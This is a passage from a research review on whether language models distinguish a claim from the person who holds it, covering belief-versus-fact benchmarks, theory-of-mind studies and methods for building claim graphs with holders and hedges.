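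## Do language models keep a claim apart from the person who holds it?

Many of the graphs in the last section did not record who held a claim because their formats had no field for it, but the models that filled them in might also have contributed to the problem. If a model cannot distinguish "Chen claims that drug D lowers mortality" from "drug D lowers mortality", a better format will not help much. Researchers have tested this ability with short invented texts, which let them control who believes what and whether each belief is true.

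### Acknowledging a false belief

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced the KaBLE benchmark. It starts from 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, such as history, mathematics and medicine. Half are true, and the other half have a detail changed to make them false. Inserting each sentence into 13 templates gives 13,000 questions. The final version of the study, from November 2025, covers 24 models.

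In one template, a user states a belief and then asks about it: "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The model can answer "yes", "no" or "undeterminable". The right answer is always "yes", because the question is about what the user believes, not whether p is true.

Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that GPT-4o answered 98.2% of these questions correctly when p was true but 64.4% when p was false. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. James Zou, the study's senior author, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. If a user believes that humans use only 10% of their brains and asks ChatGPT what fraction they believe humans use, ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth instead of answering the question.

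Models did much better when the belief was someone else's. The newer models in the study (GPT-4o and later) averaged 62.6% accuracy on false beliefs when the believer was "I" and 95% when it was "James" or "Mary". According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), accuracy on these third-person questions fell by only 1.6% in newer models when the belief was false, compared with 15.5% in older ones.

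The third-person result matters more for claim graphs, because a review that discusses Chen's finding reports a third person's claim. Papers also contain many first-person claims, such as "we show that drug D lowers mortality", but KaBLE does not cover cases like these, where "we" is not the person asking the model a question.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. When the question became "Do I *really* believe that p?", the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6%. The task list that Suzgun and colleagues published counts both "yes" and "undeterminable" as correct, so in the answers marked wrong, the model must have told users that they did not believe what they had just said they believed.

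In every KaBLE template about whether someone holds a belief, the right answer is "yes". This includes the template with two people, "James believes that p. Mary does not believe that p", where the question is about James. A model that always answered "yes" would get full marks on these tasks. KaBLE therefore cannot detect a model that attributes Chen's finding to Diaz, which would be a serious error in a claim graph.

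### Inability or a misunderstood question?

DeepSeek R1's 14.4% is well below the 33% expected from picking one of the three answers at random. A model that merely found the question difficult should not do so badly. It seems more likely that R1 was instead answering whether p is true. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT*, likewise called the failure "a premature fact check".

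Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested this explanation. Newer models had by then replaced the ones in the KaBLE study, and the ten open models they tested included some from the more recent Qwen 3.5 family. They kept KaBLE's sentences but replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions as well, such as "I was told that" and "I seriously doubt that". For each expression, they calculated the gap between accuracy on true claims and accuracy on false ones:

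| Expression | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| I vaguely remember | +50 |
| I am certain | +49 |
| I believe | +28 |
| I seriously doubt | −14 |

Fact-checking would produce the negative gap for "seriously doubt". Suppose a user says "I seriously doubt that p. Do I seriously doubt that p?" If p is false, the doubt is justified, so a model that checks p will answer "yes", which happens to be correct. If p is true, the model will treat the doubt as mistaken and answer "no", which is wrong.

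Users' stated confidence in a claim made a difference only when it was 100%. The five largest models were at least 73% accurate when users said they were 0% to 80% confident. At 100%, accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 points, while accuracy on true claims hardly changed.

The models' written reasoning fits the same explanation. In a sample of answers, about 43% of the reasoning consisted mainly of checking the claim. When the claim was false, those answers were right 25% of the time, and the others were right 76% of the time. This is only a correlation, since a prompt that invites fact-checking might also be harder for some other reason. Nguyen and Salim therefore added instructions that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. These are the average accuracies on false claims:

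| Type of expression | No instruction | Must check | May check | Must not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive belief ("believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain") | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| Evidence ("vaguely remember") | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| Confidence ("am 80% confident") | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| Negation ("seriously doubt") | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

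One added instruction raised accuracy on positive beliefs from 48.3% to 80.7%. An instruction cannot give a model an ability it lacks, so the models must have been able to answer many of these questions without it. The high third-person scores in KaBLE also support this, because "James believes that p" has the same structure as "I believe that p" but is weaker evidence that the person asking wants to be corrected.

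However, the right answer is still always "yes", so an instruction that made models more agreeable would also have raised their scores. Nguyen and Salim addressed this in a different experiment, in which they reduced a model's attention to the claim while it wrote its answer. (Attention determines how much each earlier word influences the next one.) In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%. When the question was whether the false claim was true, for which the right answer is "no", accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%, so the model had not just become more inclined to say "yes". But the effect was smaller, mixed or absent in the other nine models, and this control does not apply to the instruction experiment.

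Even when told not to fact-check, the models got about one in five false beliefs wrong. Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and used only single questions that came right after the statement. In a paper, several pages might separate a claim from the sentence that shows who holds it.

### Where a model separates belief from reality

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked inside language models to find out how they keep a person's belief apart from reality. They gave the models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." These models could say both what colour Anna thought the cup was and what colour it really was.

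Steele and colleagues found that a model uses the same store for believed and real values, in this case colours, and a separate selector to determine whether the answer comes from Anna's belief or from reality. They showed this by copying small parts of the model's internal state from one text to another.

To find the store, they ran a model on two texts, one where Anna believes the cup is blue and one where she believes it is red. They then copied one small part of the internal state from the "red" run into the "blue" run and left everything else alone. The model now answered that Anna thinks the cup is red, so the part they copied must control the colour.

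The same part also controls answers about reality. Steele and colleagues located it using only questions about beliefs, yet copying it changed answers about the real colour 87% to 95% as effectively. This part therefore holds a colour without determining whether that colour is a belief or a fact.

Finding the selector took a cleverer experiment:

1. The model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red. Given the unfinished sentence "The cup is", it normally says "red".
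2. The model separately reads a text about a belief concerning another object in a third colour, such as green.
3. The researchers copy a small part of the internal state from the second text to the end of the first one.

The model's answer was "blue" every time. It would have been "green" if the copied part had contained a colour. The copied part had switched the model from reality to belief without carrying over the colour of the other object. A similar part from a text about reality had the reverse effect, making the model give the real colour when the question was about Anna's belief.

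The selectors for belief and reality are mostly separate, and models depend on them in normal use. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief selector reduced accuracy on questions about beliefs from 95.6% to zero, and removing the reality selector reduced it on questions about reality from 100% to 2.2%. Removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

This design loosely resembles RDF 1.2, where a triple term holds a proposition and the graph separately records whether anyone asserts it. A model with such a mechanism can keep a simple claim tied to the person who holds it. But the selector has to pick the right source, and when a question doesn't name a believer, these models usually answer about reality.

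The result held for three families of open models, but these had only 7 or 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The texts followed a few templates and mostly concerned colours. Steele and colleagues also found that the words for the colours contained information about whether each colour was part of a belief or a fact, although the shared store did not use that information to choose between beliefs and facts. We do not yet know how the selector works when a text has a dozen holders, as a review article might.

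### Beliefs about beliefs

The drug D sentence has a nesting depth of three. KaBLE has three tasks with a depth of two. Each begins "James knows that Mary knows that p" and then asks one of these questions:

- Is it true that p?
- Does Mary know that p?
- Does James know that p?

Since "know" is factive, the answer to the first two questions is "yes". The answer to the third depends on whether James has drawn the obvious conclusion from what he knows about Mary. KaBLE accepts either "yes" or "undeterminable", which sensibly avoids assuming that people know everything their knowledge implies.

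According to Dolan, Gemini 2 Flash and some other leading models did well on these tasks, while others struggled. Even correct answers sometimes came with inconsistent reasoning. For example, a model might rely on the fact that knowledge implies truth in one answer, then dismiss what James and Mary know as irrelevant in another.

These tasks are a weak test of nesting, however, because KaBLE defines right answers only for true sentences. A model could confirm p from general knowledge while ignoring the parts about James and Mary.

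Steele and colleagues avoided this problem by using facts that a model could not know in advance. In one of their texts, Ben believes that a cup is blue, while Anna knows that it is red. The model has to complete a sentence that begins "Anna thinks Ben thinks", and the right answer is "blue". The frontier models they tested, including GPT-4o, made no errors on such texts. Each answered 60 questions, so its true error rate could still be as high as about 5%.

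Smaller models gave mixed results. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained only to continue text, scored 9%, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 94%. But the base version also answered almost perfectly when the prompt took it through Ben's belief and then Anna's view of that belief. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88% on one kind of story but only 57% to 65% on stories in which someone moved an object while its owner was away. On those stories, it mostly guessed from the order in which the locations appeared.

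A more basic limitation is that Anna is always right about what Ben thinks in these stories. A model could ignore "Anna thinks", answer what Ben thinks, and still get a perfect score. In scientific disputes, people sometimes misunderstand each other's claims. If Rao wrongly believes that Ortiz accused Chen of fraud, a graph has to record both what Ortiz argued and what Rao thinks Ortiz argued.

Steele and colleagues also tried stories with three colours, in which the nested belief differs from the simple one. Only one model, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, handled them well enough to study, and it used a separate selector for the nested belief. In another model, nested and simple beliefs shared the same store. Steele and colleagues therefore call their results on nested beliefs preliminary.

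Newer models do better on simpler stories about false beliefs. In one experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models assigned probabilities to two locations, the one where a character wrongly believed an object to be and the one where it really was. GPT-5 gave the believed location about 100% and the real one 0%, while GPT-4o was much less consistent.

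Using beliefs to plan is harder than answering questions about them. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could choose actions that would lead someone to hold a particular belief. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and people about 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 48% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34%.

Researchers disagree about what such results mean. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) notes that models in earlier studies often did much worse after minor changes to a story, and that it is unclear whether a test designed for people measures the same ability in a model.

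### Puzzles about who knows what

A model that has seen many similar stories might answer by analogy instead of working out what each person knows. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) tried to distinguish these two approaches using Muddy Children, a well-known logic puzzle.

Imagine two children who can see each other's foreheads but not their own. Only the girl's forehead is muddy. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks each child whether they know if they are:

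1. The girl sees that the boy is clean, so she knows she must be the muddy one and says so.
2. The boy sees that the girl is muddy, which does not settle whether he is too.
3. After hearing her answer, the boy knows he is clean. If he had been muddy, she could not have been sure about herself.

The boy learns about his own forehead by reasoning about what the girl knew. Gabay and colleagues created three versions of the puzzle, each with ten participants. One was the original, and another replaced the children with gymnasts who wanted to know if they had reached an Olympic final. The gymnast version sometimes gave the model the name of a real celebrity whose fame suggested the wrong answer. In the hardest version, each gymnast knew only some of the others' results, as set out in a ten-by-ten table, and the coach announced the maximum number of finalists instead of the minimum.

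| Version | Accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning by analogy to a known puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.6% | 62% |
| Gymnasts | 96.7% | 54% |
| Gymnasts with partial information | 66.8% | 15% |

The last column comes from 100 samples of Gemini's written reasoning for each version. In the first two versions, Gemini often recognised the puzzle and adapted the known solution. In the third, it mostly tried to eliminate possibilities one at a time and made many more mistakes. Accuracy fell for the other models in the main analysis too.

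Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models struggle when they have to reason about knowledge from scratch. That is plausible, but the hardest version also adds a table with 100 entries, and anyone solving it has to keep track of which gymnasts can see which results. A model might understand how knowledge works and still make a mistake in tracking these details. The study did not compare the models with humans, and, as Gabay and colleagues acknowledge, written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

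Most claim graphs do not require this kind of reasoning. A review usually reports that Rao disputes Ortiz's argument, so a reader does not have to infer it from what Rao has or has not read. The reasoning would matter for predicting whether Rao would still reject the argument after seeing Diaz's trial, but a graph should not supply Rao's answer to that question.

### When a doctor contradicts the test results

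The models tested on KaBLE let the facts override what someone believed. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) tested whether models also make the reverse error and let what someone believes override the evidence. It used short clinical texts in which a doctor makes a diagnosis that the findings do not support.

In one text, a woman has a fever, pain in her side and pain when urinating, and a urine culture is positive for the bacterium *E. coli*. The doctor suggests that she has pulled a muscle. The model has to label the statement "The patient has a UTI" (urinary tract infection) as following from the text, contradicting it, or doing neither. Jullien and colleagues consider the infection well established and count only "follows" as correct. One of the answers they quote describes the statement as fitting the objective evidence but labels it a contradiction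 because the doctor disagrees.

The six models averaged only 24% on these questions. They did much better when asked directly whether the findings supported the doctor's diagnosis, and four scored at least 98%. Most of the models therefore had the medical knowledge but often did not apply it when a doctor in the text had said otherwise. As with KaBLE, the wording of the question greatly affected the result.

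The 24% is below the 33% that random guessing among three answers would score. The best result, also 33%, came from LLaMA 3.2 3B, by far the smallest model, while OpenAI's o3, a much stronger one, scored 17% or 18%. Stronger models that score below chance may be making a consistent mistake, or they may be using a different standard from the people who wrote the answers. For example, strong evidence for an infection does not strictly prove it, so a cautious reader could choose "neither".

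The labels are also inconsistent in a related task. The text reports that 40% of patients' wounds had healed by day 14, with no comparison group, and the statement to be judged is that the drug speeds up healing. The task template labels this a "contradiction", but the paper's discussion treats "neutral" as correct. Each task also had only ten examples. The study shows that models sometimes defer to a doctor against the evidence, but it does not reliably measure how often.

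A program extracting claims from this text into a claim graph can record the pulled muscle as the doctor's suggestion and the culture result as evidence against it, so it should not have to choose between them. Mistaking the doctor's suggestion for a settled diagnosis becomes dangerous if someone later asks a model what the patient has.

### Choosing between "may" and "must"

A model also has to understand how firmly someone holds a claim. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, tested this by having models choose the right expression of certainty in stories about hidden objects. Suppose a toy is in a red, green or blue box. If the red box is ruled out, the toy *may* be in the blue one. If the green box is ruled out too, it *has to* be in the blue one.

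Of the eight open models tested, the four with 70 or 72 billion parameters scored between 80% and 95%, and the four with 7 or 8 billion scored between 51% and 72%. Adults scored 97% to 100% on a similar task in an earlier study. The models were more accurate when the answer was "has to" than when it was "may". If a model makes the same mistake with "may" when it records Ortiz's argument, it turns "confounding may explain the finding" into "confounding must explain the finding".

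Another experiment asked models to choose between "know", "believe" and "doubt". In one story, Ella leaves a pear in a bottle and goes out, and Hunter moves it to an envelope. The models were better at choosing a verb for where the pear was than for where Ella would look for it. Even the larger models scored only 61% to 73% overall.

The scoring seems too strict. Nothing in the story suggests that Ella won't look in the bottle, so a model could reasonably use "know" for the prediction that she will, but the scoring accepts "know" only for facts about the pear and "believe" for predictions about Ella. Li and colleagues did not give the test to people, who might also have disagreed with the expected answers. All eight models are now old, and none was a reasoning model. Choosing a verb from scratch is also harder than copying one, and a model that extracts claims can usually copy the author's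 "may".

### From short stories to scientific papers

These tests make it unlikely that today's best models flatten claims because they cannot distinguish a claim from its holder. The newer models in KaBLE got 95% of third-person false beliefs right in 2025, and the frontier models in Steele and colleagues' study made no errors on simple nested ones. When models failed, it was often because they answered a different question. An instruction to extract "the facts in this paper" could cause the same confusion, since a model might reasonably leave out the holders and drop the claims it thinks are false.

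However, a good score on these stories does not show that a model can track who holds which claim in a paper. "James believes that p" puts the holder, the attitude and the claim next to each other. In a paper, these three parts are often scattered, and a reader has to find and connect them before answering a question like those in KaBLE.

The stories also involve different attitudes, expressed with verbs such as "believe", "know" and "doubt", which take a claim as their object. Rao instead finds an argument unconvincing, and may or may not think the drug works. A model could pass every test in this section and still record Rao as agreeing with Chen.

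Many scientific claims also lack a settled truth value, unlike KaBLE's sentences. That may make extraction easier in one respect, because a model has nothing to correct when it reads a new claim about drug D. A model is probably most likely to correct claims that researchers have since rejected. For example, a nineteenth-century paper might attribute malaria to bad air. A graph of the history of medicine needs to record that claim and who made it, so a model that replaced bad air with mosquitoes would misreport the paper, even though mosquitoes do spread malaria.

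## Which changes to models, prompts and context reduce the errors?

Larger models track beliefs better, and reasoning before answering helps on some tests, but both can make a model too quick to assume that a belief is false. Changes to prompts, output formats and the text a model receives are probably more useful for claim graphs because they address problems in papers, such as a claim whose holder is named several sentences earlier. Tests on short stories and fact-checking give only a rough idea of how much these changes would improve extraction.

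### Larger models and more training

Three studies from 2026 used the same 192 short passages. In one passage, David puts some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. In another version, David watches her move it. The model then completes a sentence such as "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The right answer is the garage if David was away and the fridge if he was watching.

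In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, which covers 41 open models, accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. The best model scored 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people.

Size helps only if a model also gets enough training text. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) compared the OLMo 2 models with the older Pythia models, which were trained on about a tenth as much text. The Pythia models did no better than chance at any size.

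Larger models also got worse at one kind of story. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, report these accuracies for OLMo 2 models that had not yet had any post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions:

| Parameters | David was away, "thinks" | David was away, "goes to get" | David was watching, "thinks" | David was watching, "goes to get" |
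|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29% | 25% | 75% | 77% |
| 7 billion | 56% | 4% | 69% | 100% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 54% | 19% | 90% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 83% | 35% | 75% |

The two largest models apparently treated "thinks" as a sign that David was wrong. This is somewhat reasonable, because a narrator who knew that the wine was in the fridge would normally write that David *knows* it is there. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* found that this bias was about as strong in people as in the average model. But "Chen thinks that drug D lowers mortality" does not mean that the drug doesn't work, and a model with this bias could wrongly record that the writer disagrees with Chen.

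Post-training does not reliably remove the bias. Across the 17 open models that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested, training to follow instructions weakened it somewhat, while training to reason made it stronger. They also tried to control the bias directly in a 7-billion-parameter model. They measured how the model's internal state changed when a sentence contained "thinks", then subtracted that difference as it answered. Accuracy rose when David had been watching but fell when he had been away, so the fix mostly replaced one error with another.

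Another weakness is more worrying for attribution. Rivière and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model usually located an object correctly at the beginning and end of a story, but when they asked who had put it in its first location, the model tended to name the character who moved it later. A similar mistake in a claim graph would credit Chen's finding to Ortiz.

None of these three studies included the leading closed models. Frontier models made no errors on the simple nested stories in the last section, so larger size and better training have probably fixed the easiest cases.

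### Reasoning before answering

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested Claude with its reasoning turned on and off. In one puzzle, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but it corrected itself when asked why. On 14 puzzles of this kind, designed to mislead models, Claude averaged 71% with reasoning and 50% without.

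de Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more consistent without giving them a new ability. That fits the Jake example, though 14 puzzles are too few to show it in general. Reasoning also failed on a puzzle where someone moves a flower onto a suitcase, in plain view. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that the owner would look for the flower where he had left it.

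The same paper reproduces results from a 2025 study led by Hyunwoo Kim, which separated true beliefs from false ones in stories about objects that someone moves:

| Model | False beliefs | True beliefs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no reasoning stage | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
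| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini answered almost all questions about false beliefs correctly but got most questions about true beliefs wrong, so its average accuracy hardly changed. A test that covered only false beliefs would have shown a large improvement. o1, however, got better at true beliefs with more reasoning.

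Reasoning helped more clearly on FANToM, a set of conversations in which some people miss part of what the others say. A model gets credit only if it answers a whole group of related questions correctly. On the strictest measure, o1-preview scored 44.4% and GPT-4o 11.1%, but o3-mini scored no more than 1.9% at any level of effort. The strict scoring resembles claim extraction, where one wrong holder can make a whole chain wrong. These models are all old, so it is worth testing a new model for the trade-off seen in o3-mini rather than assuming it has one.

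### Training on examples

Developers can also train a model on the task itself, but if the examples are too similar, the model may learn only their pattern. In *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained a version of GPT-3 on 6,000 stories about who believes what. It scored 98.5% on new stories with the same structure, but 51%, 68% and 32% on three sets with slightly different plots.

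In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) briefly trained small models on up to four answered questions, then asked a new one about related material. On Hi-ToM, a set of stories with nested beliefs, accuracy rose from 41% to 54% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 33% to 47% for GPT-oss 20B, but did not change for Qwen 2.5 7B. Training on the stories without the answers helped none of the models.

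A new paper doesn't come with answered questions about it, so the training examples would have to come from other papers. FactBank, the news corpus that labels chains of holders, would be a good model for collecting them. The GPT-3 result suggests that the examples should vary in wording and structure and include sentences where the nearest name is not the holder.

### Asking who says it, then whether it is true

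A model can correctly identify what someone believes but fail to use that belief in its next answer, and a reminder in the prompt can help. In one of the stories that Saxena and colleagues used, Mary picks up a can of Pringles that contains mouldy chips and walks to the cashier. Llama correctly identified whether the character was aware of the problem in 99.4% of such stories, but it predicted the right behaviour, such as Mary paying for the chips, in only 28.9%. Adding a reminder about the character's state of mind to the prompt raised this to 63.2%.

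For claim extraction, this suggests asking separate questions and copying each answer into the next prompt:

1. Which person, paper or group does the text credit with this claim?
2. Which words show how firmly they hold it?
3. Does the writer of the text accept it, reject it or take no position?

The question of whether the claim is true can come later, in a separate step. The instruction not to fact-check, which greatly improved answers about false beliefs in the last section, belongs with the first three questions. Asking what Chen reported may also be safer than asking what Chen thinks, because the word "thinks" biases some models.

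A model can still answer the first question incorrectly, and the later prompts will then repeat the error. Separate questions also take more compute than a single request because the model has to process the passage several times.

### A format in which claims can contain claims

Good answers are of little use if the output format has nowhere to put them. The formats in an earlier section often had one field for a claim and none for a third party. A recursive format, meaning one whose definition refers to itself, solves this with two rules:

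- A **claim** has a holder, an attitude, a hedge and some content. The content is either a statement or another claim.
- A **statement** has a subject, a relation and an object. The subject and the object can each be a thing or a claim.

Here is the drug D sentence in this format:

```
{
  "holder": "Rao 2025",
  "attitude": "finds unconvincing",
  "hedge": null,
  "content": {
    "holder": "Ortiz 2023",
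    "attitude": "argues",
    "hedge": "may",
    "content": {
      "subject": "confounding",
      "relation": "explains",
      "object": {
        "holder": "Chen 2021",
        "attitude": "finds",
        "hedge": null,
        "content": {
          "subject": "drug D",
          "relation": "lowers",
          "object": "mortality"
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

In this output, the "may" is attributed only to Ortiz, and the claim about mortality appears only inside Chen's finding. A program can convert the output into six of the seven RDF 1.2 triples in the earlier encoding. The seventh, which records that Ortiz's argument disputes Chen's finding, would need an extra field.

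A format can include fields for the holder and the hedge, but the model can still fill them in incorrectly. If the model attached "may" to Chen or replaced Chen with Diaz, the output would still be valid. Nesting also duplicates claims. If five papers criticise Chen's finding, it will appear in five separate outputs, and a program will have to recognise the copies as the same finding.

### Starting with the innermost statement

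Giving each claim an identifier avoids the copies and lets the model build the chain one layer at a time:

- **C1:** drug D lowers mortality
- **C2:** Chen finds C1
- **C3:** Ortiz argues that confounding may explain C2
- **C4:** Rao finds C3 unconvincing

The model first identifies a statement about the world, C1. It then checks whether the text reports anyone commenting on that claim, and repeats the check for each new claim. Chen comments on C1, Ortiz on C2, and Rao on C3. Nobody comments on C4, so the model stops.

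The program must store C1 as a statement mentioned in the text, not as one asserted in the graph. Otherwise, a failure after the first step would leave a flattened claim in the database.

Some evidence supports working in this order. The small model described in the last section, which usually failed on nested beliefs, answered almost perfectly when the prompt dealt with the inner belief first. In CLAIM-BENCH, staged prompts also worked better on long papers than a single request did.

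Vinod and Erk (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking*, measured the effect of splitting claims for a different task. A model breaks a claim into facts of at most 25 words, each with a single predicate. A smaller model checks every fact against a passage and, if it is unsure, against the web. Another model then combines the results. These are the F1 scores on 300 biomedical claims:

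| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 66.7% |
| Without web search | 62.0% |
| Without splitting claims into facts | 60.3% |
| With a majority vote instead of the final model | 52.1% |

Splitting added 6.4 points, but how the system recombined the facts mattered more. The gain over a simpler method was also small, since GPT-5 mini with web search scored 65.8% without these steps.

Building a claim graph with the same kind of splitting could cause flattening. The drug D sentence has several predicates, so a model that follows the rule strictly might produce "drug D lowers mortality" as a separate fact. The splitting step should therefore keep each claim linked to whoever made it.

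A mistake in C2 would also make C3 and C4 wrong, so a final step should turn the whole chain back into a sentence and compare it with the original.

### Cutting papers into pieces

Many programs divide a document into pieces, or chunks, and give a model only the ones that seem relevant. Vinod and Erk's system uses overlapping chunks of about 420 characters, which is only a few sentences. Imagine that a review contains this passage:

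> Ortiz (2023) offers another possible explanation for Chen's result, though the hospital's records cannot confirm it. Doctors gave drug D mostly to patients with mild disease. The lower death rate reflects this choice, not the drug. Rao (2025) finds the argument unconvincing.

If a chunk begins with the second sentence, it contains two statements with no mention of Ortiz, Chen or any uncertainty. A model that reads only this chunk could reasonably record that the review blames the doctors' choice of patients. The chunk also shows that Rao rejects an argument but not whose argument it is, and even a better model could not recover a name missing from its input.

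Overlapping chunks reduce the problem, because a passage that is split in one chunk may be whole in another. But Vinod and Erk's system picks the chunk whose meaning seems closest to the fact it is checking, which favours sentences that repeat the claim over the sentence that says who holds it.

Giving the model the whole document avoids splitting it into chunks. In Vinod and Erk's test, OpenAI's o1 read the source abstracts whole and scored 64.9%, compared with 62.0% for the chunk-based system without web search. The two used different models, so chunking may not explain the gap. Abstracts are also short enough for any current model to read in full.

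With longer documents, however, models that extract everything in one pass tend to miss more, as in CLAIM-BENCH. A sensible compromise is to give the model the whole paper, or at least the whole section, but ask about one paragraph at a time. This uses more computing power because the model processes the same text repeatedly.

### Making claims stand alone

Another remedy is to rewrite each claim, while the surrounding text is still available, so that it makes sense on its own. The passage about doctors would become:

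> Ortiz (2023) suggests that doctors gave drug D mostly to patients with mild disease, which may explain the lower death rate in Chen's (2021) study.

A program can now store or search for this sentence without losing the holder or the hedge. The rewriting instructions must explicitly require both. Without the holder, a program could merge Chen's finding with a review's report of it, as the system behind the graph of 1.4 billion claims can.

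Rewriting can also make a claim sound more certain, and in the earlier study of X-ray reports this problem grew with repeated paraphrasing. A program should therefore rewrite each claim only once, from the original text, and keep that text next to the new version.

Sometimes the missing information is pages away. A review might describe Ortiz's method in its introduction and mention its weaknesses only in the discussion. The typed claim network therefore collects every paragraph in which one paper cites another. Collecting only those paragraphs would miss one that refers to "this objection" without a citation, so a program also needs to work out what such phrases refer to.

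Each claim should carry its source and quotation through every later step. This allows some simple checks:

- If the holder is Ortiz, at least one quotation should contain Ortiz's name or citation number.
- If the hedge is "may", that word should appear in a quotation.
- If the stored claim has no hedge, the quotation should not contain one that applies to it.

A program can do the first two checks by searching the text. The third requires a model, because a hedge in the same sentence may belong to another claim. The checks can show that the passage mentions Ortiz, but not that Ortiz is the right holder.

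### Belief graphs outside the model

In 2023, language models were much worse at nested beliefs, and Sclar and colleagues had a program keep track of them instead. Suppose Alice puts some celery in a basket and leaves, and Bob then moves it to a box. The program handles the question "Where does Bob think Alice will look for the celery?" like this:

1. It keeps one graph of the real situation, one for each character's beliefs, and one for each character's view of another's beliefs.
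2. After each sentence, it updates the real situation and works out who saw the change.
3. It updates a belief graph only if everyone in the chain was there. Alice did not see the celery move, so the graph of what Bob thinks Alice believes still has it in the basket.
4. To answer the question, it selects that graph, gives the model only the sentences behind it, and asks "Where is the celery?"

A program updates the graphs, so the model never has to reason about beliefs. This method raised GPT-3's accuracy on a standard set of stories by 38 points, to 92%. GPT-4 went from 58% to 100% on one set with changed plots, and from 97% to 100% on another. All the models did worse when the stories used more varied wording, because the program made more mistakes in updating its graphs.

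The number of graphs grows quickly. Three characters and two layers of belief require up to 3² = 9 graphs, and 100 researchers and three layers would require up to a million. A claim graph avoids this growth by storing only the views that someone has reported. However, it cannot use the rule about witnesses, because researchers learn about each other's work by reading, and a program cannot infer what Rao has read from where Rao was.

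Newer small models gain much less from the idea. Saxena and colleagues recreated it as two prompts, one that asks the model to list who believes what and one that asks it to answer from the list. They also tried giving the model answered examples. These are the accuracies on Hi-ToM:

| Model | No help | Belief list | Examples from related stories | Examples from other stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
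| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4% | 47.5% | 60.3% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.7% | 43.0% | 60.6% | 48.2% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 32.6% | 25.7% | 39.5% | 29.3% |

The list helped two models slightly and hurt the third. This is not quite a fair test of the original method, because the model had to write the list itself and could still see the whole story when it answered, whereas the 2023 program removed the sentences a character did not know about.

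Most of the large benefit from related examples disappeared when the examples came from other stories, which are the only kind a program would have when reading a new paper. The answers in the related examples may have revealed facts about the story in question.

Frontier models already make almost no errors on simple stories, so they have little left to gain there. An outside record might still help them follow a dispute through dozens of papers, but neither version of the belief tracker was tested on that.

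### Recording who said what in an agent's memory

An AI agent that works on a literature review for several days cannot keep every paper in its context, so it writes notes for later. If it reads the review about drug D and writes "drug D lowers mortality", it leaves out that the claim is attributed to Ortiz. When it returns to the note a week later, it won't be able to tell whose claim it was.

A safer note keeps several things apart:

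| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Drug D lowers mortality |
| Holder | Chen 2021 |
| Where the agent read it | Review 2026, page 4 |
| Quotation | "Chen's (2021) finding that drug D lowers mortality" |
| Related notes | Ortiz's argument (note 17), Rao's reply (note 18) |
| Who wrote the note | The agent, 3 March 2026 |

The notes have separate fields for the holder and the place where the agent read the claim because the agent has not read Chen's paper. If the agent later finds the same claim in two more reviews, the notes will show three reports of one study instead of three studies. The same format works for conversations. If a user tells the agent that drug D is safe, the user is the holder, and the agent should not later present the statement as something it found in the literature.

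Many agents summarise old notes to save space. Each new summary may drop a claim's holder or make the claim stronger, so an agent should copy the fields unchanged and shorten only its own comments.

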